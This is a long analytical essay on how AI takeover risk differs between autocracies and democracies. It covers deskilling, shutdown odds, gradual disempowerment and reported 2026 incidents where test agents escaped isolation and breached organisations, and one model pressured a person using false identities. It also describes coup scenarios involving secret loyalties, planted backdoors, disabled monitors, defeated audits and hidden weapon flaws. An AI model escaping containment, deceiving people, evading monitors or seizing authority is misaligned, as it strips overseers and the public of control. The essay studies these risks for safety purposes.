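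A dictator's succession plans could lead to an AI takeover without the AI seizing power. 80,000 Hours describes a ruler who gives an AI system full control of the army, surveillance and cyber defences so that it will keep pursuing his goals after he dies. While he is alive, he can at least notice when it misunderstands him. But if he tells it to preserve national unity, and ten years after his death it starts closing every school that teaches in a minority language, nobody will have the authority to tell it that he meant something else.

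### Losing the skills to govern

People can also lose the ability to take back control, even if no one stops them, because they no longer know how to do the work. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues documented a small version of this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), a study of four Polish clinics that had started using AI to spot adenomas, which are growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In examinations done without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards.

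Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The comparison covered only about three months on either side of the change and was not a randomised trial. The clinics were also much busier afterwards, so tiredness may explain some of the drop. The doctors could still do the job, though less well. A government department that stopped doing its own work for a decade would probably lose much more of its skill.

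The threat-ranking system replaced 400 analysts in the interior ministry. If each year 10% of them die, move away or forget too much to be useful, 236 are left after five years and 139 after ten. If rebuilding the department takes at least 100 of them, it becomes impossible within 14 years, unless someone who still knows the work can train new ones. By then the old manuals would describe databases that no longer exist. A takeover therefore becomes harder to reverse each year, even if the system does nothing to defend itself.

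Past recoveries have relied heavily on people who already knew how to run the country. After Japan surrendered in 1945, the American occupiers governed largely through the existing Japanese ministries. In Iraq in 2003, American occupiers dismissed tens of thousands of members of Saddam Hussein's Ba'ath Party from public jobs and dissolved the army, and the new administration struggled to provide basic services. Iraq could at least rehire some of the people dismissed, but a state that had run automated ministries for 30 years would have few experienced officials to rehire.

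The blog Cold Takes points out that ageing and death have always limited how long any group stays in power, and that a lot changes when rulers hand over to successors or one generation replaces another. It is discussing digital people, minds that run on computers and need not age, but the point applies equally to AI systems. The humans they ruled would still die and have children, and after two generations few people would remember how the tax office had worked or what it was like to dismiss a government.

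Pluralistic societies lose skills too. The Polish clinics, for example, are in a democracy. But pluralistic societies have an advantage because their firms, regions and courts usually automate at different speeds, so some people may still have skills that everyone else has lost. This protection shrinks as cheaper automated services drive the slower organisations out of business.

### Whether an autocracy is easier to shut down

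Concentrating AI in a few places could make a takeover easier to reverse. If one system runs the country from three data centres, people who want to stop it have three places to attack. If the same model also runs on the computers of thousands of companies, hospitals and town halls, they may have to find every copy. Suppose each attempt to shut down a site independently has a 90% chance of working, and the system recovers if even one site survives. People would then succeed about 73% of the time with three sites (0.9^3) and about 12% of the time with twenty (0.9^20).

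But those figures assume that people can get to the sites. A system that had taken over the state would control the guards, the entry passes and the switches at the power company. If this cut the chance of success at each site from 90% to 30%, the chance of shutting down all three would be less than 3%. People would then be more likely to shut down twenty sites they could still enter than three under the system's control.

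Hidden copies would weaken the advantage further. If the system had put two copies abroad and people had an even chance of finding each, their chance of success would fall from 73% to about 18%, even if they could enter all the sites at home. Forethought argues that a single, well-guarded project makes it harder for models to escape, but this holds only while people run the security. A manual breaker with human guards would preserve the advantage of having few sites, but those guards could also cut off the ruler's government at any time.

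A brittle state might also fail sooner. Ceauşescu's rule had looked secure a month earlier, but he fled Bucharest six days after protests began in Timişoara. He fell that quickly because his army changed sides, which automated units under the AI system's command would not do.

An automated state could still break down by accident. A system that ran the power grid, payments and food distribution might make an error big enough to disable itself. That would give people a chance to regain control, which they might never get under a sturdier state. But they would have to restore water, electricity and food within days, and few of them would know how. They would also hesitate to switch the system off on purpose, because the hospitals would fail along with the police.

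### When other countries could intervene

Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people in under four years. Refugees described the killings from early on, but no government intervened until Vietnam invaded in December 1978, after repeated Cambodian attacks across its border. Tanzania overthrew Idi Amin of Uganda in 1979 after his army invaded Tanzania. Governments seem to respond more readily to attacks on themselves than to what a regime does at home. A misaligned system that respected its neighbours' borders and paid the state's debts might give other governments little reason to intervene.

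Foreign governments might also find out late. When the North Korean leader Kim Jong Il died in December 2011, the South Korean and American intelligence services apparently learned of it from North Korean television two days later. An AI system that could imitate a ruler's face and voice might hide his loss of control for much longer. Foreign governments could watch for new data centres in satellite images, or for a ruler who stopped meeting visitors in person, but a reclusive dictator building data centres for his own use would produce much the same signs. A false alarm could also be disastrous. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist.

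Intervention would be easiest early on, before the system controlled nuclear weapons or had copies in other countries. At that stage, outsiders could cut the state's network links, stop exports of chips and spare parts, freeze its foreign bank accounts, or bomb the power lines to its data centres. Once the system had nuclear weapons, it might respond to an attack by destroying the attackers' cities.

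Other states can also do more to check a takeover in a democracy than in a dictatorship. Democracies tend to have allies, foreign journalists and joint military commands, so outsiders are more likely to hear of trouble, and an elected government could ask them for help with little fear for itself. A dictator who had lost control of his AI might hesitate to invite in countries that would put him on trial, and might spend the early period, when help would be most useful, trying to fix the problem in secret.

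### How a takeover could spread

Harari writes in *Nexus* that dictators are probably the weakest spot in humanity's defences against algorithms. He argues that a paranoid ruler might trust AI more than his defence minister and let it supervise his most powerful weapons, and that if the AI then made a mistake or pursued an alien goal, the consequences would reach far beyond one country.

According to 80,000 Hours, about half the world's countries count as autocracies, so roughly 90 rulers might make this mistake. If each independently had a 1% chance of losing his state to a misaligned system over a decade, the chance that at least one did would be about 60%. The 1% figure is invented. Other countries would be exposed to the consequences of any such loss, however well they governed themselves.

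A misaligned system that controlled a state would have advantages that one hiding on stolen computers would not. It could buy chips and electricity legally, borrow money, send diplomats and keep inspectors out. It might then extend its influence in several ways:

- It could sell or give its threat-ranking software to friendly governments, whose interior ministries would then depend on it.
- It could threaten its neighbours. 80,000 Hours points out that a state with far better AI might not need to fight, since rivals might give up control of critical systems under threat.
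- It could frighten other countries into automating their own armies quickly, with too little testing, which would create new openings for misaligned systems that had nothing to do with the original one.

Whether this works depends on the size of the state. Most autocracies could not make advanced chips, and the few companies and countries that supply them could stop selling to the state. A takeover in a small, poor country would be a catastrophe for its people and would give the AI system a place to hide, but it probably would not let the system conquer other countries. Harari's warning applies most to the few autocracies with nuclear weapons, large economies or their own AI industry. 80,000 Hours also thinks totalitarianism may be most likely to shape the long-term future through control of one of the most powerful countries.

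After a worldwide takeover, no country would remain outside the system's control. No foreign army could invade, no exile government could broadcast from a safe country, and no engineers elsewhere could preserve skills that people at home had lost. People would have to find everything they needed for recovery under the system's control. Caplan's dilemma about heirs would also disappear, because a world with one government has no freer country to learn from or fall behind.

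On Econlib (2008), Caplan quotes his estimate of a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand. In the chapter he lowers this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25% if there is only one. A highly simplified calculation by 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%. Both estimates concern regimes that people set up and involve a lot of guesswork, but the 250-fold gap between Caplan's conditional figures shows how much he relies on other countries to end a bad regime.

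Caplan also worries that governments might create a world authority because they fear global catastrophes, including those caused by AI. An authority strong enough to halt dangerous AI everywhere would make a takeover less likely to start, but an AI system that captured it would control the whole world. 80,000 Hours accepts that the danger is real and does not know how to weigh it against the benefits. A treaty that let independent governments inspect one another's AI projects would probably be slower to stop a dangerous one, but if one government fell, the others would still have their own armies, engineers and power supplies.

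## How exposed pluralistic societies are

Pluralistic societies have fared better than autocracies at most of the steps so far. But most frontier AI companies are private firms in democracies, above all the United States, so a misaligned system capable of a takeover might well appear there first. Any of these firms can make a mistake, and ministries, banks and newspapers in the same countries can hand their work to AI without a ruler ordering them to.

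### The five steps without a ruler

Suppose the company that makes the interior ministry's threat-ranking system also sells it in a democracy, and the system has the same hidden goal there of keeping its reports in use. Several developers compete in the democracy, and each decides when its own product is ready, so a flawed system is more likely to go into service.

A dozen institutions then buy it, each for its own reasons. The police use it to rank suspects, the court service to summarise case files, the national auditor to choose which departments to inspect, and a newspaper to sort tips from readers. An engineer who suspects a fault in the software can still write to the newspaper, but the same software may rank her letter last.

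The police chief lets the system assign patrols, and a bank lets it freeze suspicious accounts, but nobody gives it authority over the country. The system can get the engineer out of the way without soldiers by freezing her account and canceling her building pass. If a court orders the police ten years later to stop using the system, they may no longer have enough staff to manage without it.

The table below puts invented numbers on this, starting from the pluralistic society in the first worked example.

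| Step | Pluralistic society | The same society after its institutions automate |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned system is at work | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Nobody who could act notices in time | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| The system gains authority | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| People or machines carry out its orders | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Nobody reverses the result | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| All five | about 1.1% | about 11.5% |

The automated society still has elections, courts and a free press, but its risk is slightly higher than the example autocracy's 10.8%. The biggest change is at the fourth step, where machines have replaced people who might have refused. The result also depends on the institutions all buying the same product. If the court and the newspaper used another developer's model, they would be more likely to notice the fault.

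### How gradual disempowerment works

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues explain why institutions might automate this far even if nobody wants the result and no AI system is plotting to take power. Their argument has six parts:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because nothing works without human labour. In the United States, wages have made up about 60% of GDP for over a century and consumer spending is about 70%, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people.
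3. AI becomes a cheaper substitute for people in nearly every job. As institutions come to need people less, votes and strikes lose their force.
4. AI also pursues whatever institutions already reward more effectively than people do, including things that are profitable and harmful.
5. Trouble in one part of society spreads to the others. Companies can spend their profits from AI on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.
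6. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence decisions, and may struggle even to feed themselves.

Competition drives the third part. A firm that checks everything its AI does will lose customers to one that does not, and a country that keeps people in charge of its army may fall behind its rivals. People also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, so replacements become scarce even before AI takes over the work.

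In some oil-rich countries, governments need less tax from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would likewise be freer to disregard its citizens' wishes. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI to draft laws and interpret existing ones.

Institutions in a pluralistic society can restrain one another, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one to repair another can move the problem instead of solving it. If the government taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs, those people keep an income but now depend on a state that no longer depends on their work. This puts them in a weaker position than taxpayers.

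The process could begin while people still appear to be doing the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that unaided workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such a team's work reflects the AI's values more than its human members' values, and the team wins business because it is faster, important work drifts away from what people value.

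Institutions would probably hand decisions to AI more slowly if each chose for itself than if a ruler ordered them all to. If each of ten independent institutions has a 10% chance per year of handing its main decisions to AI, an average of about 3.5 would still have people in charge after ten years, and about 1.2 after twenty. A ruler could automate all ten in one year. The extra years help only if people use them to slow the process or to keep the ability to reverse it.

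A society can also depend on AI without being disempowered. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes how much influence people have at a given time from how likely they are to lose it permanently, and counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence. A city that relies on AI to run its water supply still has control of it if engineers can take over. The danger is that those engineers all retire and the city is left with legal authority over the water company but nobody able to take over from the AI.

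### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks that the convincing gradual disempowerment scenarios either require misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that if AI takes everyone's job, the income from AI still goes to the people who own the companies and computers. If AI systems did earn their own money, governments could tax it at more than 50%. People with money would also still decide what news and entertainment AI produced, because they would be the customers.

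Davidson finds it especially hard to see how the most powerful people would lose control. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. If their AI were aligned, it would warn them before they lost power, and they are few enough to agree on a response. He guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of human power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

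One reply is that formal power does not guarantee real power. Britain's tax authority still bears the king's name, but the king has almost no say in what it collects. The directors of a company run by AI might similarly sign decisions they could not evaluate. The comparison is imperfect, however, because Charles I and James II faced opponents who raised armies against them, which looks more like an ordinary takeover than a drift into powerlessness.

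Much of the disagreement is about how much a competitor loses by keeping people in charge. Suppose two companies start out the same size and would grow equally fast if one of them did not insist on human control. If human control makes that company 1% smaller relative to its rival each year, it will still be about 61% of the rival's size after 50 years. If it loses 10% a year, it will be about 0.5% of the rival's size. A single delay at the start, for instance to make sure that its AI was aligned, would set it back much less than either of these yearly losses. Nobody knows which of these cases is most realistic.

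Davidson also points out that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, whereas a sudden takeover may not. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes the related criticism that accounts like this one assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment would probably bring strikes and new laws before institutions had automated everything, and the pauses of 2026 show that companies can interrupt their own work when something goes wrong.

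The version Davidson finds more persuasive goes badly for pluralistic societies. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms selling products built on their models. Customers come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant dangers, so companies selling more truthful AI lose business. People who refuse to use misaligned AI own a shrinking share of the economy. A sole ruler who saw this happening could forbid it, but in a competitive world each company that held back would lose customers to the rest.

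Gradual disempowerment could happen without any AI system seeking control, so it would not by itself be a misaligned takeover. But it would remove the people who could refuse orders and the skills needed for recovery, so a system that did seek control would face less resistance. Pluralistic societies are therefore safer only while many of their institutions still depend on people.

### Fragmented systems that escape oversight

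Democracies have already automated some coercive work, and their oversight of it has gaps. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez compare six systems: Flock Safety's licence-plate readers in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain, the Dutch system SlimmeCheck, the Israeli army's Lavender, a Chinese policing platform and Russia's Sfera. They found that the same features make authoritarian practices possible in democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. They had expected these features to differ greatly between types of government. The features included police use of data collected for other purposes, weak rules against misuse, and staff who ignored the procedures for human oversight.

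Security services and armies often ran centralised systems without formal oversight. Fragmented systems also lacked oversight, because so many agencies and companies shared responsibility that none was accountable for the whole system. Flock's cameras, for example, serve thousands of American police forces and other customers, many of which let one another search their data. A town council may control its own cameras but cannot easily find out what officers in another state do with the images. In 2025, journalists used public records to show that local officers had searched the network on behalf of federal immigration agents.

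Fragmentation therefore made misuse harder to prevent, but the press could still discover it. Amsterdam also abandoned SlimmeCheck, which screened welfare applications for possible fraud, after a 2023 trial showed it was biased. Six cases are too few to show how often oversight fails in either kind of state. The researchers also chose only systems with enough public documentation in English, which probably leaves out the most secretive ones.

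Courts and agencies can also lose the capacity to oversee AI because it produces more than they can handle. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) gives the example of a million polite, well-argued submissions to a government agency. None breaks a rule, but together they overwhelm the people who have to read them. Aligning each model more carefully would not help, because no single model is misbehaving. If the agency also had to investigate AI accidents, it would have less time to do so.

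### How the breaches of 2026 came to light

The AI incidents of 2026 test how well pluralistic societies notice misbehaving AI. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them had been using an unauthorised message board.

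Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, saying it suspected an autonomous AI agent. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that OpenAI, which ran the agents, detected unusual activity on 19 July, three days after that announcement. OpenAI then connected the activity to the attack and admitted its role on 21 July.

The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) covers the incidents that followed. The table compares some of them with the Hugging Face attack.

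| Target and AI developer | When it happened | How it became public | Time until public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July, ending on the 13th | Hugging Face announced the intrusion, then OpenAI admitted its role | 3 days for the attack, 8 for OpenAI's role |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Anthropic reviewed over 141,000 test runs and announced the results on 30 July | Three months or more for the earliest |
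| Another company (Meta) | During security testing | Meta announced it on 5 August | Unknown |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Google confirmed it on 18 September after questions from The Wall Street Journal | About four months |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | The prime minister announced it on 24 September | 98 days |
| Philadelphia police website (Anthropic) | 18 July | Anthropic announced it on 9 October | 83 days |

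The April date for Anthropic's first breach comes from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

The Medicare portal held only aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the Australian government said the agent had reached no personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it. In Philadelphia, an Anthropic model had sent the police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The website treated the tip as spam, so no detective acted on it.

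Most of the targets do not seem to have discovered the intrusions themselves. The Associated Press describes only Hugging Face as detecting an intrusion on its own. Anthropic found its three cases in its own records and then contacted the organisations. So it mattered a great deal that the AI companies were willing to search their records and publish what they found.

The first public case may also have encouraged the others. Anthropic's announcement came nine days after OpenAI's, and Meta's came six days after Anthropic's. If Hugging Face had kept quiet, or a government had been able to silence it, some of the later disclosures might not have happened. Google's disclosure came after questions from a newspaper.

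Independent researchers found other cases. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, reported that agents had made crude attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. It told the Canadian government on 28 September, four months after the first attempt. The government said it had found no sign of a successful breach. Transluce could not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, though they resembled earlier activity by the company's agents.

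Having several developers gave less protection than one might expect, because some of them used the same contractor. The startup Irregular was running the security tests during which the Meta and Google models broke into other companies. Its spokesperson said the Meta episode involved a test environment problem that Anthropic had already disclosed. One fault could therefore affect every company that used the contractor, just as it could affect every guard force that runs the same AI model.

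On 23 October Anthropic disclosed a more worrying case. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute that summer, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had used false identities to pressure a real person into approving harmful software. The company found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", even after telling the model that it was dealing with real people. Anthropic said its newer models were less likely to act this way.

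The public can also wrongly suspect AI when ordinary systems fail. In November, failures disrupted Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said a technology contact believed superintelligence could be responsible, though Mullin himself was 98% sure the failures were not cyberattacks. According to IBTimes UK, investigations pointed to ordinary faults, including a router installation at the aviation agency and a software bug at JPMorgan. Each organisation could examine its own equipment, so the explanation did not depend on one official's opinion.

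### Investigators, senators and regulators

Outsiders investigated the Hugging Face attack as well as reporting it, but they depended heavily on OpenAI's cooperation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an inquiry by two METR employees and a Redwood Research scientist, who spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They reported on 26 August and stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. But OpenAI had defined the period covered by the incident, and the three could examine only what it agreed to show them, whereas American air accident investigators can secure the wreckage and demand records.

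METR then called for deeper investigations of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wanted answered, including whether agents had colluded, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had taught them to misbehave. Such an investigation could take weeks or months. These questions matter for a misaligned takeover because an investigator who knows only which systems the agents entered cannot tell whether the next model will have the same fault.

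Congress acted more slowly. Senator Josh Hawley cited "new, disturbing evidence" when he opened an inquiry with a letter to Altman dated 9 September, seven weeks after OpenAI admitted its role, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He asked 16 questions and gave the company until 1 October to answer, according to The News International's *OpenAI faces senate probe after Rogue AI agents breach Hugging Face* (2026).

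On 30 September Hawley chaired a hearing on attacks by AI agents, at which Altman declined to appear. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Hawley wanted developers to pay for damage their systems cause, and that senators disagreed about whether slowing down would let China take the lead. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI in California, asking the court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission. OpenAI called the case meritless.

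An official at the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, also confirmed an industry-wide investigation on 30 September, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, according to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026).

None of these bodies needed permission to ask questions, which is supposed to be the main advantage of a pluralistic society. But an inquiry has a much weaker effect than an order to stop. Within three months of the attack, there had been an independent report, a Senate hearing and a lawsuit, but no American court or regulator had forced OpenAI to change how it tested its agents, and the company's pauses were voluntary.

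The incidents give mixed evidence, mainly about the first two of the five steps. Several developers had misbehaving systems, and some cases stayed hidden for three or four months. A system trying to gain authority over an institution might do a lot in that time. But the agents were often conspicuous, and outsiders found some of them without inside access. The incidents provide little evidence about whether people would refuse an AI system's orders or could reverse a takeover, because none of these agents commanded anyone.

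### The missing record from autocracies

No autocracy has published a comparable set of cases. China has several advanced AI developers that may have had similar accidents, so the long list of American incidents doesn't mean Chinese laboratories are safer.

The silence reveals little. Suppose that before hearing any news, someone thinks there is an 80% chance that a Chinese developer's agents broke into somebody's systems in 2026. If such a breach had a 10% chance of becoming public, silence should lower that estimate to about 78%, and if it had a 90% chance, to about 29%. The true chance of publicity is probably higher than 10%, because a foreign company could catch agents that broke into its systems, as happened with OpenAI's. A breach inside China would be easier to keep quiet.

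Even complete Chinese records would be an imperfect test, because China is not yet an AI-enabled autocracy. The 2026 incidents are therefore good evidence that pluralistic societies bring failures to light, but we can infer little from them about how many more failures these societies have than autocracies.

### When AI is too capable for any society to stop

The form of government may affect the risk of AI takeover only in a middle range of AI capability. A weak system could not take over a democracy or a dictatorship. Courts, elections and uncooperative police officers might obstruct a system roughly as capable as a large criminal organisation, but probably not one that could outthink every government, copy itself faster than people could delete it and disable the armies of neighbouring countries.

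Suppose that, on an invented scale, any system above capability 1 could take over a heavily automated autocracy, while a pluralistic society could hold out until capability 8. The type of government would then decide the outcome only between 1 and 8, which is three doublings. AI would pass through that range in one year if capability doubled every four months, or in six years if it doubled every two years.

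A misaligned system that could plan ahead might also behave well until it was strong enough to defeat any society, instead of acting within that range. No parliament would have seen a reason to stop it before then. But waiting would be risky for the system, because its developer might retrain or replace it, or a rival's system might overtake it.

The most important reply is that the upper limit is not fixed. A society with several developers would have other AI systems to help it find and resist the misaligned one. The outcome would then depend on the gap between the attacker and the defenders, and if they improve together, the limit rises. This reply fails if one developer gains a long lead, or if the defending systems share the attacker's goals or cooperate with it.

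The more automated a state is, the less capable AI has to be for people to lose control. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control as a result of AI far below superintelligence, even if the AI doesn't gain control itself. An unreliable system that could not overthrow a government staffed by people might seize one whose ruler had already put it in charge of the police.

Some signs would help to place a real system:

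| Question | Below the range | Within the range | Above the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people switch it off? | Its developer can do so | Several organisations have to work together | It survives a joint effort by many countries |
| Does it need people? | Staff have to keep it running | It needs people for electricity, chips and repairs | Machines under its control supply all of these |
| Who can detect it? | An ordinary victim | Investigators with several independent sources | Nobody, even with AI from other developers |
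| How quickly can it act? | Slowly enough for routine checks | Over weeks or months | Before any government can meet |

By these signs, the agents in the Hugging Face attack were below the range for a society that people still run. An ordinary company caught them, they needed OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI could shut them down. But they came closer on speed, since they acted for days before their developer noticed.

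People close to the incident expect this to change soon. According to IBTimes UK, Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet through a vast network of hijacked computers. That would meet the first test for being within the range and perhaps above it. However, such agents would still need people to run power stations and make chips. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

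AI systems' dependence on human workers is probably the best single sign to watch, because it changes more slowly than software. As long as a system depends on workers in many countries, they could in principle stop supplying it, and it would have to deceive or coerce them to keep its supplies. In a pluralistic society, those workers have unions, courts and newspapers that might tell them what they are supplying. Once machines can build and repair everything the system needs, the form of government can still influence whether anyone builds such a system, but probably not whether people can stop it.

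## When a human power grab comes first and an AI takeover follows

Someone could also use AI to seize power in a pluralistic society and turn it into an autocracy. They would have to give an AI system enormous authority, secretly and probably in a hurry, while most of the people who could supervise it would try to stop the power grab if they knew. A misaligned system would have an unusually good chance of taking over at that moment. But if the new ruler's orders still work afterwards, that is some evidence that the AI does what the ruler intends. Researchers disagree about how reassuring this is.

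### Three routes to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways one person or a small group could use AI to seize a state. The report is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, well beyond what existed when it was published.

One route is singular loyalty, in which a leader replaces people, sometimes openly, with AI systems that obey him rather than the law or an institution. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president announces that AI will take over work throughout the executive branch, and demands that it put his directives first and check only minimally whether they are legal. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts let him go ahead. In another scenario, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system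 that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers wanted ethical limits too, but managers said these would harm productivity. The system will plant hidden loyalties in its successor if its managers ask, as long as no law forbids it.

An AI has a secret loyalty if it is secretly disposed to serve someone other than the principal it appears to serve. Suppose a chief executive has replaced most of his staff with obedient AI. He tells it to make the next generation of systems loyal to him, and each generation does the same to the next. Eventually the army buys robots that run on a descendant of the original system, and no other human needs to know that they are loyal to him.

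Experiments suggest that such a disposition could survive ordinary safety training. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The researchers knew what triggered it because they had planted it, but an outside auditor would not know the trigger.

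The third route is exclusive access. If a few people have far more capable AI than everyone else, they could seize power with an ordinary obedient model that has no special loyalty to them. At the extreme, one person could direct millions of copies to design weapons, look for gaps in the constitution, or hack into autonomous weapons the army already owns. That person would not need engineers who might go to the press. Exclusive access also makes secret loyalties harder for outsiders to detect.

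All three routes remain open if developers have unknowingly failed to align their AI. Forethought thinks a coup using "deceptively misaligned" systems, which hide their real goals behind apparent obedience, might well succeed for a while, "until the deceptively misaligned AI systems seize power themselves". A plotter is less likely to use an obviously misaligned system, so the dangerous case is one that has passed whatever tests he gave it, and he has reasons to test it less than anyone else would.

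### A company head takes power

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, from the AI Futures Project, is the most detailed story of a coup using secretly loyal AIs. It is about a fictional company called OpenBrain.

1. In July 2027 OpenBrain has hundreds of thousands of AI programmers at work. Its chief executive fears that the government will nationalise the company or regulate it out of existence. He has private access to a version of its model, Agent-3, that never refuses a request and keeps no logs, and he asks whether it could make the company's future systems loyal to him.
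2. Agent-3 thinks it could, if somebody disabled certain monitors and gave it access to certain databases and computers. The chief executive already has many of the permissions. He gets the rest from a few submissive employees by pretending to investigate spies.
3. In August copies of Agent-3 retrain the company's systems on doctored data. The next model, Agent-4, appears to follow OpenBrain's rules but serves the chief executive, and it later builds Agent-5 to do the same.
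4. The government sets up an oversight committee and takes away his special access, too late to matter. When some committee members consider grabbing power for themselves, Agent-4 exaggerates the risks and talks them out of it.
5. In early 2028 the government in effect shuts down the rival American projects and gives their computers to OpenBrain. The rivals' bosses demand that their own AI audit Agent-5, which recognises the tests and defeats them.
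6. Agent-5 spreads through the economy and leaves hidden flaws in the software of the army's autonomous weapons. On social media it promotes favourable stories about the chief executive. He ends up like a Japanese shogun, with the president as a ceremonial emperor.

The story assumes that developers give AI the goals they intend, but that nobody can reliably check what goals an AI has. The writers admit that these assumptions are in tension, since it is hard to see how developers would know their training had worked. They also assume that one company has a large lead and that its head wants power.

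AI Futures Project's staff put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator at 2% to 20%, assuming no AI takeover. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is 40% likely would multiply those figures by 0.6, for an overall chance of 1.2% to 12%. The estimate excludes every case in which a chief executive tries to become dictator this way and the AI ends up in charge.

The plot needs very few changes to fit that case. Suppose Agent-3 had acquired a goal of its own in training. It would have asked for the same permissions and for the same monitors to be disabled, including some meant partly to catch misaligned AI. It would then have trained Agent-4 to serve its own goal. The chief executive, who has no technical expertise, could not have told the difference. Later events could have gone the same way, including his rise in popularity, until he gave an order that the AI would not carry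 out. AI Futures Project acknowledges that the two versions "look basically identical from the outside".

### A puppet president

A head of state could fall into the same trap without any secret loyalty. Suppose the interior ministry's threat-ranking system has a hidden goal of keeping its own reports in use. The president it serves expects to lose an election in six months, and the opposition has promised to scrap the system.

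1. The system reports, with some truth, that opposition leaders have been talking to a foreign government.
2. The president asks what he can do. The system drafts an emergency decree, lists the commanders who would object, and recommends that the new automated guard units receive their orders through its own network.
3. He postpones the election. The guard units surround parliament and arrest the commanders on the list.
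4. The system hands him the country. It briefs him every morning and carries out nearly everything he asks. Foreign governments recognise him, and chip manufacturers keep selling to him, because they believe they are dealing with a man who makes his own decisions.
5. Four years later he decides to buy a newer system. The order goes astray, and the engineer who was supposed to install the replacement turns up on the threat list. He dismisses the interior minister and nothing changes.

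For those four years, the president and any observer would have called this a human dictatorship. By the time he learns otherwise, he has imprisoned the commanders who might have helped him.

The Abbasid caliphs, who ruled much of the Islamic world from Iraq, had a comparable experience with human guards. Al-Mu'tasim, who became caliph in 833, built up an army of Turkish slave soldiers, partly because they had no ties to local factions and depended on him. In 861 Turkish officers murdered his son, the caliph al-Mutawakkil. Four more caliphs ruled over the next nine years, and at least three of them died violently. In 945 the Buyids, a military dynasty from northern Iran, took Baghdad but left the caliphs on the throne for another century because the caliphs' endorsement was still useful. An AI system that controlled a state might keep the president in office for the same reason.

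### What a successful coup reveals about the AI

Lukas Finnveden made the opposite case in an online discussion of the Forethought report. A plotter has to trust AI to seize power for him, and he cannot easily use people to control the AI because most people oppose his plan. So an attempted coup makes it very easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself. If the AI gives power to the plotter instead, that suggests alignment was going well. Finnveden concluded that the remaining risk of an AI takeover would then be much lower than before.

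Bayes' rule shows how strong this evidence is. Let m be the probability, before the coup, that the AI is misaligned. Let h be the probability that a misaligned AI would hand power back to the plotter, and assume that an aligned one always would. Once the plotter has received power, the probability that his AI is misaligned is

m × h / (m × h + 1 − m)

Suppose the prior probability that the system is misaligned, m, is 30%, and that a misaligned system would hand power back one time in ten, while an aligned one always would. If the system hands power back, the probability that it is misaligned falls to 0.03 / 0.73, or about 4%, so the plotter has good reason to worry less about misalignment.

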